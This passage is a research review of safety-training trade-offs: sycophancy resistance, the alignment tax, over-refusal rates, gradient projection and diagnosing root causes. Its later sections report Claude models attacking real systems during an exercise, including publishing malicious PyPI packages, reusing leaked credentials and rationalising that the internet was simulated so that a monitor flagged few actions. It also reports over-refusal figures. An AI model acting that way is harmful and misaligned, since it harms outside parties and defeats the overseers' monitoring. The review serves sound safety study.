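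Lee's simulated user questioned every answer, whether right or wrong, and gave no reasons. Misleading pressure does more damage. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), it lowered accuracy in every model tested, by an average of 6.3 points. Models abandoned a right answer in 19.4% of trials and corrected a wrong one in 6.1%. Reducing sycophancy could therefore help more in this setting, provided the model still listens to users who are right.

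### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can achieve this. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the better one. Some models learned only to keep a right answer when a user disagreed without evidence. Others also learned to correct a wrong answer when given a reference note.

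The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. The four question sets cover common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), obscure facts (PopQA), fact-checking (EX-FEVER) and algebra problems (AQuA). The last column gives accuracy on the first answer, before any feedback.

| Questions | Training | Gives in to pressure | Corrects error after seeing note | First-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
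| TruthfulQA | Resist pressure | −26.6 | +0.1 | +5.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Both | −20.8 | +11.9 | 0.0 |
| PopQA | Resist pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +7.8 |
| PopQA | Both | −46.9 | +13.5 | +5.6 |
| EX-FEVER | Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −7.1 |
| EX-FEVER | Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +2.6 |
| AQuA | Resist pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 | −5.7 |
| AQuA | Both | +11.1 | +7.3 | +0.4 |

Training the model only to resist pressure worked on all four sets, but on fact-checking and algebra it also made the model much less willing to accept good evidence. On algebra problems where the user presented the evidence as a personal opinion, the correction rate fell by 53.2 points. This may be because the training data only ever rewarded the model for keeping its answer. The Gemma experiment had the opposite flaw, since every answer a user proposed was correct.

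Training on both lessons helped, but across four models and four sets of questions, it failed to improve both behaviours together in 7 of 16 cases. After training to resist pressure, Qwen3-8B, which had rarely given in before, gave in more often on every set.

Resisting pressure had no consistent effect on first-answer accuracy, which rose in eight of the 16 cases and fell in the other eight, with an average change of about −0.2 points. This counts against the idea that training a model to resist pressure makes it generally more accurate.

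More capable models show a similar conflict. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave each model a suggested answer that differed from its first answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic. But when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. In half of the questions the suggestion was right and the model's first answer was wrong, so some of this resistance led Opus 5 to keep wrong answers.

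These two models may differ only in how confident they are. However, when Shapira and colleagues used prompts to make the same model less sycophantic, it also became less willing to trust reliable sources, and the two effects were closely correlated. They then took two small open models with billions of weights and removed the 1,000 weights that most supported sycophancy. The models deferred less to users and kept nearly all their general ability, but they also made fewer useful corrections when a reliable source disagreed with them. Ordinary capability benchmarks would miss this loss because they don't test such corrections.

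Training that rewards correct reasoning may avoid some of this conflict, because it doesn't reward stubbornness. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) had models explore many lines of reasoning about questions where a user was pushing a mistake. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers and each step that made the model more certain of the correct answer. They report that this greatly reduced sycophancy and maintained general capabilities in three models of about 7 billion parameters.

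Such gains may not carry over to every kind of sycophancy. In *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), RL reduced the tendency to adopt an answer suggested in the question by 15 to 17 points, but reduced giving in to "Are you sure?" by at most 4. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that deferring on facts shares a mechanism with overpraising a user's work or validating their moral views. Fixing the flattery in the GPT-4o update might therefore leave a model as willing as before to accept good evidence, but also as likely to agree with factual mistakes.

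## When does safety training lower performance, and can the loss be avoided?

Safety training lowers performance most often through forgetting, where the model loses part of a skill, and over-refusal, where it keeps the skill but declines harmless requests.

Forgetting is possible because the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) support everything a model does. Each training step computes a gradient, which shows how to change the weights to improve performance on the current examples. If all the examples are about safety, the gradient doesn't reflect performance on mathematics or translation, and the step may disturb weights that those skills need. Sun and colleagues compare this to continual learning, the problem of learning new tasks without losing earlier ones. They don't claim that forgetting explains every loss, since poor data and badly calibrated refusals can also contribute.

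Over-refusal can arise when the training data contain many refusals but few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The model may then learn to refuse anything that mentions killing, including a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. In a benchmark score, over-refusal can look the same as forgetting, where the model loses a skill during training, but the two need different remedies. Adding examples of harmless requests can correct over-refusal, while forgetting requires some way of protecting the skill.

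### Losses in reasoning models

Some of the largest reported losses come from reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied three such models, each with 32 billion parameters and built from the same Qwen model. Reasoning training had made them better at mathematics and science but less safe. One, s1.1-32B, gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful test questions, compared with 16.7% for the original Qwen model.

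The researchers fine-tuned each reasoning model on 1,000 safety examples, going through them five times. They used two datasets. DirectRefusal follows each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a flat refusal, while SafeChain contains long reasoning about each request. The table gives the results for s1.1-32B as percentages.

| Model | AIME24 (competition mathematics) | GPQA (science) | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
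|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Safety training lowered reasoning accuracy by 30.9 points with DirectRefusal and by 7.1 with SafeChain. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than the Qwen model was before any reasoning training. Every DirectRefusal example contained the same brief reasoning, so the model may have learned to think briefly about everything. But brevity may not be the whole cause. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety training with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning.

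On the other two models, DirectRefusal lowered GPQA scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's score by only 1.0 point, perhaps because the SafeChain answers, which a related DeepSeek model had written, were close to what DeepSeek32B would have written anyway. But it improved safety less, reducing harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of the third model, LIMO32B, by 8.1 points without making it safer, as harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

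All these losses are relative to the model before safety training. Huang and colleagues did not report results for a model fine-tuned equally hard on 1,000 ordinary examples, so part of the loss may come from intensive training on a small, narrow dataset, whatever its subject. SafeChain had reported that its data improved reasoning on some benchmarks, which also suggests that the loss depends on how the training is done.

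A survey by Wang and colleagues defines the safety tax as a loss of performance that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably" cause. More recent measurements show a smaller and less uniform loss. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five existing safety training methods on DeepSeek reasoning models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, averaging each model's scores on five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Fourteen of the 15 resulting models scored below the original, typically by about 2 points and at most by 9.0, and the other scored 0.1 points higher.

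### A geometric account of the tax

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, tries to explain why some skills suffer more than others. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which can be treated as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving these points in one direction makes the model safer, and that moving them in other directions makes it better at particular skills. For a single skill, the theory defines:

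tax rate = cos²(angle between the safety direction and the skill's direction)

For several skills, the rate is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space spanned by the skills' directions. An angle of 60 degrees between the safety direction and that space gives a rate of 0.25, the square of cos 60°, and an angle of 90 degrees gives zero. Young interprets a rate of zero as meaning that safety can improve without any loss of capability, and a rate of 1 as meaning that any gain in safety requires a loss of capability.

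But the rate is a square, so it is never negative and cannot represent a gain. It is also the same for angles of 60 and 120 degrees, which have opposite effects on capability. The table applies Young's equations to a change of length 1. The third column shows what happens to capability if the whole change goes towards safety, and the last column shows how much safety can improve if capability has to stay the same.

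| Angle | Tax rate | Capability change when safety rises by 1 | Safety gain with capability fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.25 | +0.5 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 120° | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 180° | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The equations in Young's paper imply that safety and capability rise together when the angle is near zero, and that the hard case, where more safety lowers capability almost one for one, is at 180 degrees. Young's description instead places the hard case near zero. The tax rate therefore measures how strongly safety and capability are linked, and the sign of the cosine shows whether more safety raises or lowers capability.

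In theory, aiming for a small capability gain in a direction that also favours safety can sometimes produce more safety than holding capability fixed, a result Young calls "negative tax". For example, when the safety and capability directions are 60 degrees apart, safety can rise by 1 instead of 0.87 while capability rises by 0.5.

Young reports no experiments. He or she shows that several earlier findings fit the theory but does not count them as evidence, because other theories would fit them as well. One prediction is that developers could measure the directions before safety training and rank skills by how much each will decline. To test this properly, they would need the sign of the cosine as well as its square, because with only the square they might predict a loss for a skill that improves.

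Young also expects safety training to lower arithmetic and translation performance less in larger models. Two unrelated directions in a space with d dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/d, so accidental overlap between safety and skill directions should shrink as models grow. Overlap that comes from the task itself would remain. For example, persuasive writing and manipulation both depend on modelling a reader's beliefs, and knowledge of chemistry is useful for both legitimate and dangerous synthesis. These predictions assume that safety and skills correspond to fixed directions, which is most plausible for small changes to a model.

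### Removing the shared part of an update

Gradient projection applies similar geometry to the training steps themselves. In the method of Sun and colleagues, called orthogonal gradient projection, the developer does the following:

1. Choose the abilities to protect, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and collect 100 to 200 examples of each.
2. Compute the gradient for each ability on its examples.
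3. Compute the gradient for a batch of safety examples.
4. Subtract from the safety gradient any part that lies along the protected directions.
5. Update the model with what is left, and recompute the protected directions every few steps, because they shift as the model changes.

If g is the safety gradient and u is a single protected direction of length 1, then:

projected gradient = g − (g · u) u

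As a simplified example, suppose a model has two weights, and increasing the first improves its mathematics. Suppose also that the best change for safety is (−3, 4). The −3 would harm mathematics, so projection removes it and leaves (0, 4). The model still becomes safer, and its mathematics stays about the same if the step is small.

Sun and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 10,000 examples from a public safety dataset. The table shows Qwen's scores after fine-tuning on good answers followed by DPO, the training on pairs of answers described earlier. The first two rows are safety tests, and the rest measure general performance. Higher scores are better.

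| Test | Before safety training | Ordinary safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| WildChat | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 34.2 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| HHH (helpful, honest and harmless choices) | 88.8 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
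| AdvGLUE (altered language tasks) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |

On average across the six general tests, projection reduced the alignment tax from 5.1 points with ordinary safety training to 1.9. It recovered almost all of the loss in following instructions but none of the loss on MMLU. In all six combinations of model and training method, the projected model still averaged 0.1 to 1.9 points below the model the developer started with.

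Sun and colleagues' summary score, which rises from 34.0% to 42.7%, makes the benefit look larger. It averages the percentage change on each of ten tests, so a test with a very low starting score has a large influence. The rise from 0.5 to 3.0 on SimpleQA accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points. Part of the original SimpleQA loss could also have come from caution rather than lost knowledge, as with the abstaining models described earlier.

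Simpler remedies than projection also recovered capability, but they reduced safety more. One is merging, which averages the model's weights from before and after safety training. Wang and colleagues' survey describes it as the best of several methods in an earlier comparison. For Qwen, merging raised the IFEval score to 60.4 but lowered the StrongReject score from 95.5 to 73.4. Mixing 10,000 general examples into the safety data had a similar effect. However, projection needs some extra computing. In one comparison, ordinary fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes, projection 2 hours 56 minutes, and mixing in general data 4 hours 5 minutes.

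Projection protects only the abilities the developer chooses. When Sun and colleagues protected helpfulness alone during DPO, Qwen scored 1.9 on SimpleQA, compared with 3.2 when they protected truthfulness alone. Scores were also lower when the researchers never recomputed the protected directions.

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to reinforcement learning. Niu and colleagues record how the model represents general tasks internally, then project each safety gradient into the null space of those representations, which contains only changes that don't affect how the model processes those tasks. They report better safety than existing methods, with no loss of accuracy in mathematics, programming or following instructions. They used only 40% of a public dataset of human safety labels,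 and a 2025 preprint of the paper reports that using all of it made virtually no difference.

According to Young's summary, capability fell by less than 1% on most benchmarks and by up to 2.67% on mathematics and programming, so "no loss" is a slight overstatement. Capability was still well preserved, but it did not improve along with safety.

### Does projection discard possible gains?

Suppose the best change for safety in the two-weight example were (3, 4). The 3 would now improve mathematics, but orthogonal projection would still remove it and leave (0, 4). The formula removes the shared part whether it harms or helps the protected abilities, although Sun and colleagues describe the method as removing what would harm them. The null-space method also rules out helpful changes to how the model processes the recorded tasks.

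In theory, this also loses some safety, as the table of angles shows for 60 degrees. In practice, the effect is less predictable. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen with DPO alone, projection raised its StrongReject score from 63.6 to 72.6. Removing part of each safety gradient can evidently make training improve safety more, though their experiments do not show why.

At each step, *SAVeR²* computes one gradient for safety and another for reasoning. If they conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, it removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient. Otherwise it leaves the safety gradient unchanged, which keeps any helpful overlap. In the example, (−3, 4) would become (0, 4), but (3, 4) would stay the same. The method also favours reasoning examples whose gradients conflict least with safety, so it has less to remove.

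The reward in *SAVeR²* depends on more than a single judgement of whether an answer is safe. A language model checks whether the reasoning identifies a harmful request, whether the reasoning and the answer are both free of harmful content and consistent with each other, and whether the answer offers useful advice. Training also includes ordinary problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects. The table gives average scores on the same five general tests as before.

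| Size of DeepSeek model | Before | After *SAVeR²* | Alignment tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.94 | 47.39 | −1.45 |
| 7 billion | 65.50 | 64.82 | +0.68 |
| 14 billion | 73.35 | 73.84 | −0.49 |

Safety improved at every size, so the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models show joint improvements by the formula given earlier, though under the paper's own definition of the tax any gain counts as zero. The 14-billion model's gain is too small to mean much, since it got only one more answer right on the 30-question AIME24 test, which raises the five-test average by 0.67 points. The 7-billion model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell by 6 points, which the average does not show. Sun, Liu and colleagues also applied the method to the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and its MMLU score fell by 1.3 points.

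Small differences like these need error estimates, which researchers often leave out. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The conflict rule had a modest effect. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6 on MATH-500 and 32.5 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 93.1 and 33.7 for the full method. Leaving out the ordinary reasoning problems lowered the LiveCodeBench score further, to 30.1. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's gain may therefore come from extra practice at reasoning. A compute-matched baseline trained only on the reasoning problems would help to settle this.

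We also can't tell from these results whether keeping the helpful overlap is better than removing it, because the two projection methods were tested on different models with different data. A fair test would run both methods on the same model, then check whether any extra gains appear on skills where the gradients agree.

### How much do safer models over-refuse?

Sun, Liu and colleagues also measured over-refusal, using harmless requests from three collections. The table compares over-refusal with the average score on two safety tests.

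| Model | Harmless requests refused (%) | Safety score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original DeepSeek model | 5 | 52 |
| SafeChain | 2 | 59 |
| STAR-1 | 35 | 94 |
| R1-Act | 49 | 79 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 65 | 97 |
| *SAVeR²*, without harmless requests in training | 48 | 99 |
| *SAVeR²*, with harmless requests in training | 22 | 96 |

Adding harmless requests to the training data more than halved over-refusal and lowered safety by only 3 points. The model still refused harmless requests nearly five times as often as the original model did. Many of the harmless test prompts superficially resemble harmful ones, so over-refusal rates would probably be much lower in everyday use.

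This table makes the capability results for *SAVeR²* look less favourable. The 7-billion-parameter model's main safety scores match those of the version trained without harmless requests, so its reported mathematics and programming results probably also come from that version, which refused 48% of these prompts. A developer who wanted fewer refusals would need to measure the capability of the version trained with harmless requests.

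### A reward with separate parts

A developer can also design the reward so that refusing everything doesn't pay. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, divide the reward into harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness. A language model judges each answer using up to 167 questions, such as whether the answer encourages illegal activity or admits uncertainty. The basic reward is:

reward = the smaller of (harmlessness score) and (average of the three scores)

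Each score runs from −1 to 1. A harmful answer that is otherwise perfect scores −1, 1 and 1, which average 0.33, but its reward is −1. An unhelpful refusal may score 1 for harmlessness, but its low helpfulness score reduces the average. The model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it, and earns extra reward if the revision is better than the draft.

In *QA-LIGN*, Dineen and colleagues started with an uncensored version of Llama-3.1-8B, which answered harmful requests because of earlier fine-tuning. They trained it with GRPO for 100 steps on 1,600 harmful prompts. Across six safety datasets, attacks succeeded against the QA-LIGN model 18.7% of the time, compared with 34.9% for a model trained with DPO for the same number of steps. DPO took eight times as many steps to reach a similar rate, 18.4%. The QA-LIGN model refused 0.67% of harmless test requests, compared with about 5% for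 the uncensored model.

Compared with the uncensored model, the model trained with the detailed reward was safer and scored 4.09% higher on the GSM8K word problems, even though the safety prompts taught no mathematics. But the longer DPO run came within 0.15% of that score, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on the detailed reward.

One possible explanation is that the fine-tuning that removed the model's refusals also damaged its arithmetic, and further training repaired some of the damage. This is plausible for DPO, because Meta's official version of the model wrote the preferred answers used in that training. It might also be true of *QA-LIGN*, or practice at revising drafts may have helped. Comparing the trained models with Meta's official version would show whether they gained new ability or recovered what the uncensored version had lost.

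The comparison with DPO matches training steps but not total compute, since *QA-LIGN* also runs a judge on every draft and revision. The safety result applies only to the revised answers. Harmful material still appeared in the drafts after 100 steps, which would matter if users could see the drafts.

### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI changed its safety training to reduce both over-refusal and harmful answers. Its earlier approach taught models to either answer fully or refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the weakness of this approach with a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered one version in full but refused a slightly more suspicious wording that asked for the same information.

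Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. One reward model scores its safety from 0 to 1 and another scores its helpfulness from 0 to 1, and training uses the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

When a request has both legitimate and dangerous uses, a full answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving 0.1. A general explanation without dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, giving 0.6, so training favours it over both. Helpfulness includes suggesting safer alternatives, so a well-explained refusal can also earn a good reward.

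To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini. The versions had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data, and differed only in whether they learned to refuse or to give safe completions. In tests on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer on requests with both legitimate and dangerous uses, and about as safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. Among answers judged safe, its average helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4 was more than 1 point higher for malicious requests, and slightly but significantly higher for the others.

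The scoring scale explains part of this increase, because it gives a bare refusal 1 point and an answer with useful safety information 2. Human reviewers, a more independent check, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers to prompts about illegal activity as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe answers.

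On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two versions were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about 0.5 points higher for helpfulness. OpenAI used the same method for GPT-5, which was both safer and more helpful than o3. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers to the biological prompts, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the training method.

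Safe completions therefore made the model more useful than a closely matched refusal-trained model, and as safe or safer on most kinds of request. The study did not measure mathematics or programming, so it does not show whether either model lost capability compared with one that had no safety training. *ALTSTEER* (2026) pursues a similar aim by steering a model's internal activations. The model still refuses the same requests, but it explains its refusals and offers constructive alternatives.

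## How can developers find a root cause and show that fixing it helped?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers knew what caused the misbehaviour because they had built the loophole or chosen the data. A developer who finds misbehaviour in a finished model has to trace the cause back through its training. After fixing the likely cause, the developer has to check that the model behaves better and is no less capable.

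### Tracing a habit to one reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found out why its models mentioned goblins so often, a harmless but odd habit. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and some later models mentioned goblins even more often.

OpenAI first looked at where ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins occurred. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Searching conversations this way can show where a behaviour is concentrated, but not why. The Nerdy personality's standing instructions asked for playful language, and they might have caused the mentions without any fault in training.

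The company then compared the rewards for answers to the same tasks with and without mentions of goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers that mentioned these creatures. This is stronger evidence, because training would then have reinforced the habit directly. But those answers may also have been more playful in other ways. Changing only the word and scoring the answer again would show whether mentioning goblins itself raised the reward.

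Finally, OpenAI tracked the habit during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, even though the reward applied only with the instructions, so the habit had apparently spread beyond those instructions. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own answers as fine-tuning examples may have reinforced it.

OpenAI addressed the root cause by removing the reward and filtering creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so for that model the company treated the symptom by adding an instruction to the prompt in Codex, its programming tool. The evidence for the diagnosis is good, but the post does not compare otherwise identical models trained with and without the reward, or report any effect on capability.

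### Retraining on changed data

A developer can test a suspected cause more directly by removing it and training again. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri did this with OLMo 2 7B, a model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. The model refused certain harmful requests before DPO, but afterwards it often complied with them if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

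The full paper, *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), reports that this behaviour emerged gradually during DPO. This identifies the training stage responsible, but the DPO dataset contained about 378,000 examples. To narrow the search, the researchers compared the model's internal activations for a compliant answer and a refusal, and averaged the difference over many prompts to get a direction associated with the harmful behaviour. They calculated the activation difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each training example, and ranked the examples by how closely they matched that direction. In many of the top examples, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused.

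A close match does not prove that an example caused the behaviour, so the researchers changed the data and repeated DPO from the same starting point. The table compares the results with a model retrained on the original data.

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful answers | Effect on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked examples | 63% | No loss on GSM8K or IFEval |
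| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those examples | 78% | Small loss on GSM8K |
| Remove all data from four of the 20 models that generated it | 84% | No loss on GSM8K |

The researchers also removed examples at random to check whether training on less data could explain the reduction. The swap is especially informative because the prompts and answers stayed the same, so only the training signal could have changed the behaviour. OpenAI's beneficial-traits study likewise kept the trait conversations and changed the reward.

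Removing the top-ranked examples also did not increase over-refusal on a standard test. The fix therefore addressed a root cause with little or no measured alignment tax, but the researchers do not claim that it raised capability. Since 37% of the harmful behaviour remained, the 30,000 examples were not its only source.

Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops the OLMo models, describes a later Goodfire project on Olmo 3. Preference training had made the model more capable, but also more willing to answer harmful requests presented as fiction or hypothetical questions. Goodfire traced part of the change to individual examples in Dolci, the public preference dataset, and tested corrections meant to keep the capability gains. Its method also predicts some changes before a full training run, including ones developers would be unlikely to test for. For example, it predicted that the model would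 become more willing to write stories about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

Retraining is often too expensive for the largest models. *No Second Run* (2026) describes tracing unusual outputs to a data source or processing step during a single pretraining run and correcting the problem as the run continues. This leaves the developer without a comparison model, so if the behaviour then improves, the cause may be the rest of the training rather than the correction.

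### Looking inside the model

Developers can also compare a model's internal representations before and after it begins to misbehave. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) do this in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features. They first select the features whose activity differs most between the two versions of the model. Some of these differences may be unrelated to the misbehaviour, since fine-tuning changes many things at once.

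Changing a feature directly is a better test of whether it affects behaviour. In its work on emergent misalignment, OpenAI found an internal pattern that became more active when a model misbehaved. Increasing the pattern's activity made the model less aligned, and decreasing it made the model more aligned. This is good evidence that the pattern helps to produce the behaviour, but it does not identify the training data responsible. To find that data, a developer would need a further step, such as Goodfire's ranking and retraining.

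A change in behaviour can also have several explanations. In a study of reward-seeking, OpenAI considers a model that has learned from training documents that a grader prefers a certain programming style. If the model starts using that style, it may be trying to satisfy the grader, it may have inferred that users like the style, or the training may just have primed it to use the style. OpenAI therefore created conflicts between the grader's preferences and those of a user or developer, so the model had to choose.

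### Four incidents on real computer systems

Anthropic's 2026 assessment of four security incidents shows how hard diagnosis can be. In each incident, a Claude model was doing an exercise that required it to break into a fictional organisation's systems and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, a public library of Python packages, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Throughout the episode, it generally wrote that the internet it was using was a simulation.

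Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, but missed the fourth. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar severity. Such a search can prove that a behaviour happened but can't rule out other cases, because the result depends on the detector. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%.

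Anthropic initially gave this reasoning too much weight. In July, it reported that the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they thought the systems were simulated. The later assessment instead describes biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly judged only about 1% that way.

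The researchers also edited the transcripts and restarted the models from selected points. When they gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that the internet was real, just before it committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged this possibility about 88% of the time, up from about 11%. But it still took actions outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, much as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it was connected to the real internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

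Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. When the incident was replayed without edits, the model continued to interact with the company's system in about 69% of replays. Adding proof that the company was real barely changed that rate (67%), but adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%.

Replays like these can show which facts in a situation affect a model's decision, but not what in its training made it respond that way. They also begin partway through an episode, so earlier misconduct may make the model more likely to continue. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when placed immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40% when placed three turns earlier.

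### Searching for the cause in training

Anthropic searched its RL environments for the origin of the biased reasoning but found no single root cause. It used a classifier to search the training transcripts for milder forms of it, such as deciding that a forbidden shortcut was acceptable because the tests would not detect it. For Mythos 5, the classifier flagged 3.4% of attempts early in RL, 1.7% midway through and 2.0% near the end. In four other recent models, the rate also fell or stayed roughly level.

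If the rewards had consistently favoured biased reasoning, its rate would probably have risen. But a stable or falling average does not rule out a harmful influence. A few environments may reward the behaviour while many others discourage it, or the behaviour may come from an earlier stage of training. The mild forms of biased reasoning may also have little to do with the severe ones. A developer could test the rewards more directly by checking whether attempts with biased reasoning receive higher rewards than other attempts at the same task, as OpenAI did with goblins.

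Anthropic did find some suspicious environments, including simulated computer tasks in which flaws had made the intended solution unavailable. In these tasks, Mythos 5 sometimes guessed passwords or invented information, and justified this by saying that the task was a simulation. That was true, but the habit could be dangerous if the model mistook a real task for a simulation. The behaviour became less common during training, so it does not fully explain the incident. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of these tasks.

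The researchers then tested a remedy by continuing to train a version of Mythos 5 from midway through RL, using a broader set of alignment environments. In one type, Anthropic had made an ordinary task impossible, and the model earned reward only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The researchers scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, on a test kept out of training. The average was about 5.2 for the starting version, 4.1 for the final Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version trained on the broader set.

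This is good evidence that the added training helps, but it doesn't show that a lack of such training caused the biased reasoning, because training can suppress a habit that has another cause. Removing suspected environments from an otherwise identical run would be a better test of the cause. The comparison also measures only biased reasoning, so it doesn't show whether the alignment environments affected capability.

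Anthropic's newer models also behave better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These differences are much too large to be chance, but they don't isolate a cause because the models differ in many ways. Anthropic thinks better alignment training and repairs to its environments, including the freeze described earlier, both contributed. All three rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misconduct.

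Anthropic could have noticed the value of the alignment environments earlier. It trained two versions of Mythos 5 before release, and only the first was trained with early forms of these environments. The second scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the environments made the model lazier, so Anthropic released the second.

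The company now considers this a mistake. It no longer thinks the environments were a major cause of laziness, and it believes leaving them out probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually poor behaviour. The original comparison could not separate these effects well, partly because the second version also had a new penalty for unnecessary questions. The difference between the versions had seemed safe to accept because it was small and might have been due to chance.

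### Why "no significant drop" is weak evidence

Capability tests have the same problem. Suppose a model answers 70% of 200 questions correctly. Using the formulas that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends, the margin of error for a 95% interval is:

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.064

The model's underlying accuracy could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 63.6% to 76.4%. If the developer retests the model after a safety fix, the ranges for the two scores will overlap unless the score has fallen by about 13 points. Testing the difference directly is more sensitive, but the drop must still reach about 9 points to be statistically significant. A fix that lowers underlying accuracy by 5 points would therefore usually appear to cause no significant drop.

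A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer decides in advance on the largest acceptable loss, say 2 points, and assumes that the loss is at least that large until the data rule it out. With a one-sided 5% test, the fix passes only if:

measured loss + 1.645 × standard error < 2 points

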